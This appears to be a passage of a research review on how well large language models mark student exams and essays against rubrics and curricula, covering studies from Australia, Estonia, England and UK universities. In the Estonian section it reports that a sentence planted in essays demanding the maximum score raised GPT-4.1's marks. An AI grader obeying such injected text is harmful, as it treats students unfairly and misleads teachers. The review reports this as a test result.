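*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a rubric can leave out. Training Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, on 1,483 of an examiner's marks raised its agreement with that examiner from a QWK of 0.60 to 0.73. Qualified human markers had the rubric but not those marks, and the upper confidence limit for agreement between any two of them was at most 0.67. The marks seem to have contained information about the examiner's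 standard that the rubric lacked, though some of it may have been personal habit rather than curriculum.

### A pipeline built on the New South Wales syllabus

One response is to give the model far more of the official material. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, describe a system that does this for HSC economics. They built it with Studitory, an online study platform with over 5,700 registered students. It marks practice answers, not the official exams. For each question, it works as follows:

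1. It compares the question with statements from the syllabus and selects those closest in meaning. Some statements list content that students learn about, and others list skills, such as assessing the impact of a policy. Questions worth more marks get more skills.
2. It checks whether the selected statements cover the learning outcomes that the question should assess, and ranks them again or discards them if they do not.
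3. It finds the command word and looks up the official definition.
4. A language model writes criteria for the question, then divides the marks into ranges using official descriptions of performance levels. Thirteen official marking principles constrain the result.
5. When a student answers, the model marks each criterion and writes a justification that refers to the syllabus. The system stores every intermediate step so that someone can check it later.

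For a five-mark question on how other countries' protectionist policies affect Australia's current account, the generated criteria give 4 or 5 marks only to answers that clearly link cause and effect, for example by tracing how a tariff on Australian coal reduces export income. Answers that describe relevant policies but link them only loosely to their effects get 2 or 3.

Xu and colleagues tested the pipeline on answers that one tutor had marked under time pressure, making a few errors. Of the 47 questions, they set aside 10 as a source of examples and tested on the other 37. For comparison, they prompted GPT-5 directly with the syllabus, the performance levels, the command words and five examples with the tutor's marks, and asked it to predict the relevant learning outcomes and then give a mark.

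The directly prompted GPT-5 agreed with the tutor more closely than the pipeline did. Its weighted kappa was 0.64 and its concordance correlation coefficient was 0.81. The concordance coefficient has the same formula as Uto's approximation to quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), so QWK should also have been near 0.81. Xu and colleagues do not state their weights, but they probably used ones that penalize large disagreements less heavily than QWK does.

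Both methods had a syllabus, so the result does not show that marking works better without one. GPT-5 also received five of the tutor's own marks, while the pipeline's description includes no such examples, so GPT-5 may simply have copied the tutor's standard better.

A second experiment gives better evidence about whether models use the curriculum. The researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, learning outcomes picked at random from the syllabus. If the model had relied on the outcomes, random ones should have made its marks worse, but they made little clear difference. This suggests that the model marked mostly from the question, the answer and what it had already learned about good economics. Xu and colleagues also think the models' internal knowledge played a large part.

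But 37 questions are too few to settle the matter. If the concordance coefficient behaves like an ordinary correlation, a value of 0.81 from 37 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.90, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The random outcomes were also broadly worded and came from the same economics syllabus, so some may have suited the question anyway, and none contradicted what the model had learned in training. Agreement with one tutor also doesn't establish agreement with the syllabus, since a hurried tutor may mark by a general sense of quality too.

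Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, rated the pipeline's justifications better overall. Of 37 comparisons with the tutor's comments, the pipeline won 26 and tied 11. Against GPT-5's justifications, it won 19, tied 17 and lost one. But no teacher or student took part, and the judges used criteria drawn from the same official marking principles that the researchers had built into the pipeline. The pipeline's justifications also shared more wording with the official documents than the others did, but that doesn't show that the documents determined the marks.

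Early use of the pipeline on Studitory's platform adds little evidence. Between 31 January and 7 March 2026 it processed 3,166 answers, and people changed the marks of 92, or 2.9%. Nobody recorded why they changed them, and the unchanged marks may not have been checked.

### Why retrieving the syllabus does not make it decide the mark

In one case, the pipeline marked an answer wrongly because of how it interpreted the command word "discuss". A four-mark question asked students to discuss the consequences of a sustained worsening of Australia's current account deficit. The official glossary defines "discuss" as identifying issues and providing points "for and/or against", but the researchers had set the pipeline to require both sides. It gave 1 mark to a student who explained the harmful consequences well but mentioned nothing that might offset them. The tutor gave the same answer 4 marks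 and called it a model response. Xu and colleagues describe the pipeline's interpretation as incorrect, though they note that teachers disagree about whether "discuss" requires both sides.

Retrieval only finds passages and adds them to the prompt. Here the right definition was available, but the mark was still wrong because someone had changed "and/or" to "and". In other cases the search may return the wrong passage, since it looks for similar meaning rather than the rule that applies. The right passage may also omit what the grader needs. Xu and colleagues point out that a syllabus can name a concept without stating how deeply students should know it, and suggest using textbooks to supply that detail. The experiment with random outcomes also gives some reason to doubt that the model will base the mark on the passage, even when the passage is correct and complete. A justification that quotes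 the syllabus does not remove this doubt, since it may be an unfaithful rationale.

Some disagreements with the tutor did not involve the curriculum. One student's answer about transnational corporations was so badly misspelled that the tutor called it incomprehensible and gave it 0. The pipeline identified tax avoidance and environmental damage as the student's points and gave 1 of the 4 marks. How hard a marker should try to decipher an answer is also part of a marking standard, and the syllabus gives little guidance on it.

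### Estonia's national essays

Much larger trials have used official criteria directly. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, obtained 1,559 essays from Estonia's 2024 trial exams and analysed the 1,545 that had two human markers. Estonian has only about 900,000 native speakers, so models are trained on much less of it than of English. The official rubric is based on the national curriculum and has nine categories, each worth 0 to 3 points. The models marked one category at a time and received no marked essays as examples.

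The table shows the total scores, out of 27. The first column of figures shows how far a model's average was above or below the human average, which was 16.08 in grade 9 and 13.92 in grade 12. The second shows the average size of its error per essay.

| Grade and model | Above or below humans | Average error | Within human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
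| 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| 12, GPT-4.1, told not to be lenient | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

The grade 9 results are good evidence that an official rubric can work in a smaller language, even with models that are now old. Human marking of these essays is also inconsistent. In the real 2024 grade 12 exam, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker because the first two disagreed so much.

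Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within the range of human scores, but their figures contradict this. The range is also generous, because its lower end is the sum of the lower human score in each category and its upper end is the sum of the higher. Two markers who differ by one point in each category could give totals of 13 and 14, yet the range would run from 9 to 18.

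The grade 12 results suggest that the rubric did not convey everything the human markers expected. The grade 9 and grade 12 rubrics are very similar, but markers expect more of older students. The human average was about 2.2 points lower in grade 12 than in grade 9, while the averages for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models tested on both grades, were 0.8 and 0.7 points higher. The human markers seem to have raised their standard for the older students, but the models do not seem to have raised theirs enough. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be lenient lowered its average by only 0.4 points.

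Text in an essay could also lead the model to depart from the rubric. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the maximum score to 100 essays, GPT-4.1's totals rose by an average of 6.43 points.

### England's GCSE answers

Newer models did better in England. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 mock exam answers, each marked by two qualified examiners. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction, and ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The table gives the QWK for the best model in each subject.

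| Subject | Best model | Model and examiners | Between the two examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with each examiner more closely than the examiners agree with each other if its marks contain less random error than theirs. These results make it unlikely that models regularly ignore GCSE mark schemes. But all three researchers work for Medly AI, the company that wrote the mock exams, and the English result rests on only eight questions. GCSE papers and mark schemes are also easy to find online, so the models may have learned this curriculum in training. Fox and colleagues suggest that training data may explain why Google's models matched the mathematics criteria better than OpenAI's. A curriculum with fewer published materials would be a harder test.

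Average agreement can also hide these errors. If 2% of answers depend on a rule like the one about "produces energy", a grader could get all of them wrong and still have a high QWK. To find the errors, researchers would have to report results for those answers separately. They would also need to know how the models mark without the scheme, which Fox and colleagues did not test.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared marking with and without a mark scheme. Removing the scheme lowered Gemini 1.5's error from 30.25% to 26.53%. The paper suggests the scheme may have overfilled the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. This seems unlikely, because Gemini 1.5 can read hundreds of pages at once. The result shows that an older model could fail to benefit from a mark scheme, but it doesn't show that the model's physics knowledge conflicted with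 the scheme.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that they follow the curriculum. In Lin's experiment, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores when all graders had the full rubric. The graders may have agreed because they all followed the rubric or because they had learned much the same things in training.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

Following a reference too strictly causes the opposite error, the rejection of correct answers that the rubric's author did not think of. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured this using AI systems' answers to factual questions. Out of 624 answers, an LLM judge that saw only the reference answers wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the list of reference answers was incomplete. In a separate sample,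 human annotators who looked up the facts estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in the dataset were correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

Feng and colleagues' remedy is a grader that accepts any answer matching the reference and otherwise consults evidence from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer cannot influence what it finds. Compared with a judge that gave correct-or-incorrect verdicts from the references alone, the grader reduced the average credit lost by correct answers from 0.198 to 0.082 on a scale of 0 to 1 when tested on new answers, but raised the average credit given to wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073.

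This works for trivia, where the aim is to check whether an answer is true, but in marking it could bring back the problem the mark scheme was meant to prevent. Their grader gives 0.85 to an answer that is less precise than the reference if the evidence doesn't settle the question. It might therefore give most of a mark for "no air", which Pearson Edexcel deliberately rejects. The correct mark depends on whether whoever wrote the mark scheme left an answer out by accident or on purpose, and Wikipedia doesn't contain that information.

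The German marking rules in *Alice* (2026), a test of short-answer marking in schools, describe sample answers as optional aids to understanding and tell the model to judge only by the rubric's criteria. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) pairs a fixed checklist with a flexible rubric that allows credit for unusual but valid solutions. A flexible rubric suits a course that accepts any sound method, but on the English long multiplication question it would allow marks that the curriculum does not.

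### Has anyone measured the conflict itself?

No study seems to have isolated how a curriculum conflict affects the marking of student work. Experiments with swapped references isolate the conflict but use artificial answers, while trials with real students mix such conflicts with vague criteria, poor handwriting and differences in marking severity.

Researchers could test whether a model follows local marking rules by having it mark the same scripts from England's maths tests for 11-year-olds under two mark schemes. On the four questions that expect formal multiplication or division, an informal method can earn the method mark under the scheme for visually impaired pupils but not under the standard one. A pupil who reaches a wrong answer through one slip in a sound informal method should therefore get 0 under the standard scheme and 1 under the other. A model that gave 1 both times would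 be applying its own criteria for good mathematics, and one that gave 0 both times would be too strict under the scheme for visually impaired pupils.

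## Does a model apply each criterion separately?

Some rubrics call for analytic marking, in which the marker marks each criterion separately and the total is usually the sum or average of those marks. Others call for holistic marking, in which the marker considers all the criteria together and gives a single mark.

Marks for each criterion should show a student what to improve, but they can be wrong even when the overall mark is right. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 50 for content, 60 for structure and 70 for referencing, and a model gives it 70, 60 and 50. Both sets of marks average 60, so a study that compares only overall marks would count this as perfect agreement. But a student who relied on the model's marks would work on referencing when the real problem was content.

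Totals also look more accurate because averaging reduces errors. If the weights $w_k$ of the criteria add up to 1 and $e_k$ is the error on criterion $k$, the error in the total is

$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

If the total is the average of seven equally weighted criteria, and the errors on each are independent with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the error in the total has a standard deviation of only $10/\sqrt{7}$, or about 3.8. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the criteria share, so a model that is generous on every criterion is just as generous in total.

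### Fifty essays and seven criteria

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) compared totals with marks for separate criteria. The researchers, mostly at Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne, used 50 essays by first-year bioscience students at a UK university. Each essay was about 1,500 words long and came with a log of how the student had researched and written it. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, weighted differently in the total.

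GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant then marked the same essays on the same criteria in four set-ups, and the researchers calculated the totals. The table shows how far each model's average total was above or below the human average of 66.1 out of 100.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| A: rubric and essay, in a new chat each time | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| B: rubric, with all the essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
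| C: human marks as well | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| D: human marks and feedback as well | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The model and human averages for separate criteria were further apart. In set-up B, GPT-4o's average for content was 16.1 marks above the human's. In set-up A, its average for presentation was 8 marks below the human's, although their average totals were almost the same. The researchers were surprised that the models came closer to the human on criteria about the student's research strategy and reflections than on content.

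Differences on individual essays were larger still. Models' totals ranged from 24 marks below the human total to 21 above, and their marks for the organisation criterion ranged from 37 below to 40 above. Variation between runs doesn't explain most of these differences, because when each model marked 15 of the essays five times, its marks for a criterion typically had a standard deviation of about 2 to 5.

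Even the close average totals are limited evidence that the LLMs mark as the human did, because a marker who gave every essay 66 would match the human average almost exactly. According to Kay and colleagues' statistical model, an essay the human gave 50 would get about 66 from an LLM, and one the human gave 80 would get about 67. They suggest that the LLMs may still broadly recognise better and weaker essays, but a difference of one mark where the human saw thirty is weak support for that.

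Some of the disagreement may be due to the human marker, because only one person marked each essay. Both models are also old by now. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) quotes Kay as saying that the models failed "even with extensive training". That training consisted only of human marks and feedback given in the chat, which doesn't change a model's weights, so the study doesn't show how well a model trained on marked essays would do.

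Agreement is not always worse on separate criteria, though it was lower in one study. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found that the best of five open models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.60 on essays with one overall mark, 0.41 on essays with three criteria and 0.32 on essays with six. But the three collections contained different essays by different groups of students, so the number of criteria may not explain the difference.

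Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used the same essays to test overall marking and marking by separate criteria. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two markers rank pairs of essays. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.44 for the overall mark and between 0.36 and 0.50 for the five criteria.

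### Separate marks that move together

A model could judge each criterion separately and still disagree with a human marker on all of them. To find out whether it judges them separately, researchers have to look at how its marks for different criteria relate.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* used DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models to mark 3,041 answers to 50 computer science questions from a Spanish university. The models gave each answer a total score and separate scores for coverage and accuracy, for reasoning, and for terminology. The totals correlated with the teacher's marks at about 0.8, but the separate scores correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99.

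The study also reports variance inflation factors, which measure how well the other scores predict a given score:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the score's variation that the other scores account for. Qwen's factor for coverage was 44.6, which makes $R^2$ about 0.98. A teacher who already had Qwen's other two scores would therefore learn almost nothing from its coverage score. The terminology scores overlapped less with the others, with factors between 3.4 and 7.1.

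Students who cover the material well often reason well too, so we should expect some correlation between the marks. The teacher gave only one mark per answer, so the study cannot show whether a human's separate marks would have been less correlated. The correlation could also come from a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured such an effect in LLM essay marking, but its size relative to the human effect depended heavily on the calculation method.

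Criteria also seem to interfere with each other when a model scores several at once. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed the order of the criteria in prompts for judging stories and summaries. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended significantly on its place in the list. For two GPT-OSS models, the gap between the best and worst positions averaged 0.23 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Judges can also give similar scores to strong and weak aspects of a text. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) suggests that judging each criterion separately can reduce this problem, though it requires more computation.

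### Reading a mark from inside the model

Marks on two criteria can rise and fall together because the model confuses the criteria or because the qualities they measure tend to occur together in students' work. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tried to distinguish these explanations by studying activations, the numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text.

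The researchers used 25 open models from 14 families, with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models read 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Human raters had given each response one overall mark. The test's rubric has six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. Not every criterion applies to every part of the test.

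The researchers first used probing, which tests whether a quantity can be read from a model's activations. For each layer, they fitted a linear formula to predict the human mark from the activations at the end of the grading prompt, just before the model would write its own mark. They fitted the formula to all but one of the responses, predicted the mark of the one left out, and repeated this for every response.

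The table shows the results for each model's best layer, averaged across the models. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average mark every time. The last column gives the number of models whose results were significantly better than with shuffled marks, after correcting for the number of layers tried.

| Part of the test | Responses | Average length | Average best $R^2$ | Models better than chance |
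|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

So the activations contained a good deal of information about the human marks, at least for longer texts, but the models did not necessarily use it. A probe can also pick up anything that tends to accompany a good mark, such as length. The models' own marks had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human marks, and the information usually faded towards the last layer.

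### Do the criteria have their own directions?

The researchers then looked for a separate direction in the activations for each criterion. They took 26 responses with high marks and had Llama 3.3 70B make each one worse on a single criterion at a time. For grammar, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give", and for spelling, "tours" became "tuors". Two trained raters saw each original beside its damaged version and correctly named the intended criterion in all 104 cases.

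The direction for criterion $c$ is the difference between the average activations for the originals and for the damaged versions, scaled to a length of 1:

$$\mathbf{v}_c = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{original}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{c}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{original}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{c} \rVert}$$

In the emails and essays, these directions were partly separate, whereas they would be much the same if a model represented only general quality. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. After a correction for noise, the similarity was −0.10 between grammar and relevance of the argument, 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary, and 0.61 between cohesion and vocabulary. In the short answers, grammar and spelling had the same direction. This may be partly because damaging the spelling also removed capital letters from some texts.

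*Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found less separation in three small models tuned to follow instructions or to reason. For five of eight essay tasks, the average similarity between the directions for different criteria was above 0.8 in all three models. Chi and colleagues calculated the directions from ordinary essays and human marks, so if good grammar and good organisation usually occur together, the directions for the two will be similar even in a model that can tell them apart. Damaging one quality of an essay at a time avoids much of this problem.

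### Pushing the model along a criterion

Huang and colleagues used steering to test whether the directions affect the mark. They added a criterion's direction to the activations at one layer while the model read a damaged response, and measured the change in the response's mark. They calculated the mark as an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each.

If the model applied the criteria separately, a response with bad grammar should gain more from a push along the grammar direction than from a push along another. Pushing raised the mark for five of the six criteria, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average when the direction matched the damaged criterion. But a matching push raised the mark by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the effect. Pushing along the direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect, even though that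 direction was among the most distinct.

The advantage was still small (1.9%) among the seven models whose marks agreed best with the human marks. It rose to 8.3% for the quarter of directions the researchers had measured most reliably, so noise may hide some of the difference. When they removed the part shared by all the directions, the pushes no longer raised the mark. Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one main control. But Llama wrote all the damaged versions, so the shared part could include a general trace of its rewriting.

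The steering test is also less direct than it seems, because it measured only the overall mark. A grader could judge grammar and vocabulary completely separately and then add the two marks. For a response with bad grammar, pushing this grader towards a higher vocabulary mark would raise the total as much as pushing it towards a higher grammar mark, unless the vocabulary mark was already near its maximum. The original responses had high marks, so a push on the weak criterion should perhaps have raised the total somewhat more. A better test would have the model mark each criterion and check whether the grammar push changes only the grammar mark.

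The models were also much smaller than the ones schools are likely to use, and they were not deployed graders. Huang and colleagues chose base models to keep the effects of instruction tuning out of the results. They had no human marks for individual criteria, so they could not tell whether the models mix the criteria more than human raters do.

### More levels and lower agreement

Rubrics also vary in how many levels or labels they have. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the number of labels with Qwen 2.5-72B on SciEntsBank, a collection of short answers to science questions. When the model only had to label answers correct or incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. With the five labels described at the start, it matched 57% of the time, and kappa fell to 0.34.

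Some of this fall comes from the labelling scheme itself, because calling an irrelevant answer contradictory is a mistake with five labels but not with two. The prompt also named the five labels without defining them, so the model had no stated boundary between "partially correct" and "correct". Its most common mistake was to confuse these two, and it often called irrelevant answers partially correct. The result is therefore better evidence about how models apply undefined labels than about how they apply detailed rubrics in general.

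Deng and colleagues also tried deferral, in which the model passes uncertain answers to a human. They ran the model ten times on each answer and accepted a label only if enough runs agreed. The table compares the loosest threshold they tried (55% of runs) with the strictest (95%).

| Scheme | Answers marked by the model | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, loosest threshold | 98.2% | 77.4% |
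| Two labels, strictest threshold | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five labels, loosest threshold | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five labels, strictest threshold | 54.0% | 64.1% |

These figures imply that, under the two-label scheme, the model was right on about 52% of the answers that the stricter threshold removed, which is close to chance. Deferral was useful there because it sent a small group of very doubtful answers to a human. Under the five-label scheme, the model was right on about 53% of the removed answers, not much worse than on those the threshold kept. A human would have had to mark nearly half of the answers, and more than a third of the model's remaining labels would still have been wrong. A model can make the same mistake in nearly every run.

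### Checklists and expert judgement

The kind of criterion may matter as much as the number of levels. *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) compared four kinds of rubric in a postgraduate medical course at the University of Sydney. ChatGPT marked 557 answers by 215 students in five separate sessions, and its marks averaged 1.34 out of 10 lower than a human expert's.

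The table gives their agreement as intraclass correlations. A consistent difference in severity lowers the values in the first column of figures but does not affect those in the second.

| Kind of rubric | Example | Counting severity | Ignoring severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | One mark for each listed treatment the student names | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Prescriptive | Up to one mark for how correct, detailed and well structured an account is | 0.08 | 0.09 |
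| Analytic | Up to two marks for the quality, number and accuracy of rescue techniques | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Evaluative | Up to four marks for explaining how evidence supports the treatment | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The checklist did best, which makes sense because the marker only has to find the listed items. Agreement was still poor, and the small change between the columns suggests that severity was not the main reason. Each kind of rubric was also used for different questions. An answer that names treatments is easier to mark than one that weighs clinical evidence, whatever the wording of the rubric, so the study can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the question. The paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so it is also unclear which model the researchers used.

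Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, got much better results with criteria that were mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a medical student had named the most likely diagnosis. They used 631 German responses to tasks in economics and medicine, each marked by two to five people. For 91 of 103 measures (95 criteria and eight total scores), agreement among the markers stayed the same or improved when the best combination of model and prompt replaced one of the people.

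This is the best evidence here that a model can handle many separate criteria, and it came from open models that a university can run itself. But the researchers chose the best of about 50 or more combinations for each task after seeing the results, which favours the models. Matching the humans was also easy on some criteria. The human markers agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether one set of economics responses reached a clear conclusion (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.035, where 1 is perfect agreement). When agreement is that low, a model could leave it unchanged without applying the criterion correctly.

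## How do models' standards differ from those of human markers?

A model could use the right criteria and still hold students to a different standard, for example by taking eight marks off every essay. Two studies from 2026 measured such differences on a much larger scale than Kay and colleagues, who studied 50 essays. One used real university work, and the other applied methods that exam researchers developed for checking human raters.

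### 761 psychology assignments

OpRaise, a Cambridge-led research project on automated marking, published *AI in University Assessment* in May 2026. For the study, 125 students at three UK universities volunteered 761 psychology assignments that their universities had already marked. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked them again out of 100. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) published the fuller analysis in October, in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*.

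The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model from 27 candidates, and tested the models on the other 608. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table shows how often each marker chose the same degree class as the university, with QWK in brackets. A First starts at 70 marks, an upper second at 60, a lower second at 50 and a Third at 40. Anything below 40 is a Fail.

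| Marker | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% (0.493) | 47.8% (0.409) | 36.8% (0.334) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.3% (0.484) | 56.5% (0.378) | 34.3% (0.318) |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% (0.609) | 47.8% (0.345) | 35.4% (0.282) |
| All three combined | 63.2% (0.607) | 52.9% (0.420) | 34.9% (0.344) |

The percentages look worse when compared with giving every piece of work an upper second, which would have been right about 53% of the time at Cambridge and 36% at Manchester Metropolitan. The combined models were right 35% of the time there. Their marks for the Manchester work had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human marks, so they partly matched the human ranking, but this didn't make their choice of class more accurate than the upper-second baseline.

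Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. The combined models' correlation of 0.68 at Cambridge is within that range, their 0.48 at Nottingham is at the bottom of it, and the Manchester figure is below it. Each assignment in the OpRaise collection had only one final mark, so nobody knows how closely these universities' own markers would have agreed.

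### Middling marks for the best and worst work

All three models gave marks too close to the middle of the scale, a pattern called central tendency bias. The table shows how far the models' marks were from the human marks on average.

| Human mark | Models' marks, compared with the human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 higher |
| 50–59 | 2.9 higher |
| 60–64 | 1.7 lower |
| 65–69 | 3.9 lower |
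| 70 and above | 11.9 lower |

When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. This ratio is the slope of the line that best predicts a model's marks from the human marks:

$$b = r\,\frac{s_m}{s_h}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of marks, and $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the standard deviations of the model's and the human's marks. The slope is shallow if the model uses a narrow range of marks or if it disagrees with the human about which work is better. Both were true of these models. Their standard deviations were 0.46 to 0.83 times the human ones.

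Even a perfect marker would show some of this pattern. Some assignments get a First because the human marker was generous, and a perfect marker would give them less. If human errors are random, a perfect marker's slope equals the reliability of the human marks, which would be between 0.47 and 0.93 based on the 1997 correlations. The models' slopes were 0.25 to 0.30, so noise in the human marks probably explains part of the compression but not all.

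The models were also slightly harsh overall, which was easier to correct. Adding 3.9 to every mark Claude gave reduced its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459. Also stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.58. Stretching doesn't improve the model's judgement of individual essays, and a marker who can't reliably tell which work is best makes smaller errors by staying near the average.

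Explicitly telling the models to avoid bunching marks in the middle improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Including the university's full rubric in the prompt didn't help any model either, and it increased Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks. This suggests that the models marked largely by a standard they already had.

Other studies also found compression, but the overall direction of the bias varied. The ChatGPT models that Kay and colleagues tested compressed the marks but were usually more generous than the human marker, and the models in the Estonian trial by Karjus and colleagues erred in both directions. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found compression in GPT and Llama models on essays by American school pupils and by undergraduates learning English. Newer generations of these models did not consistently agree with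 human raters more than older ones did.

### Length and vocabulary

OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to longer assignments and to those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. These features were almost unrelated to the marks that humans gave. Range of vocabulary was the best predictor of the models' combined marks. Its effect was small to medium, and came more from Gemini and Claude than from GPT.

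In the October analysis, the models' combined marks correlated significantly with 20 of 33 measured features, and the human marks with five. This comparison somewhat favours the human markers, because an average of three marks contains less random noise than a single mark and so correlates more strongly with almost any feature. The models' correlations were stronger than the human ones for 29 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

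The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes the models as rewarding "style over substance". That claim goes further than the evidence, because students with a wide vocabulary may also have better ideas. The researchers would have had to change the words while keeping the argument the same to show that vocabulary itself raised the mark.

Mathew and colleagues found nearly the opposite on length. Compared with human raters, their models were generous to short, undeveloped essays and harsh on longer ones with small language errors. The two findings may be compatible. In the school essays, human marks rose steeply with length, so a model that rewarded length slightly less than the raters would seem generous to short essays. In the psychology assignments, human marks depended very little on length, so even a mild preference for longer work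 would stand out.

### The models agree with one another

When OpRaise had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero. The models also agreed closely with each other. Every pair had a QWK above 0.74, higher than any model reached with the human markers. At least two of the three chose the same degree class for over 99% of the assignments, although all three did so for only 56%.

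Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share their errors. All three models marked too high, or all three too low, on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with an expected 18.8% if their errors had been independent. This would explain why combining the models was no better than using the best one at each university, since averaging only cancels errors that differ.

However, the models may agree partly because they are accurate. If a human marker mistakenly gave a weak essay 72 and three models correctly gave it 60, the analysis would count three model errors in the same direction. The researchers tried to adjust for the human mark statistically, but three perfect markers would still agree with each other completely on essays with the same human mark. Only a second, independent human mark could show how much of the models' agreement is shared error.

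### Why the universities are not a clean test of local standards

Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan supplied different kinds of work, so the gap between them does not show that models know one university's standards better than the other's. The University of Cambridge reports that all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester ones from coursework, while Nottingham's were a mixture. The students, questions and markers also differed, and the students had volunteered, so they may not represent their year groups.

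In May, the researchers suspected that the range of grades explained the gap, because a model that gives middling marks is most accurate where most work is middling. The October analysis found that the combined models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and that the difference in grades accounted for only 0.4 of that. Even among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. Nottingham, not Cambridge, had the narrowest spread of marks.

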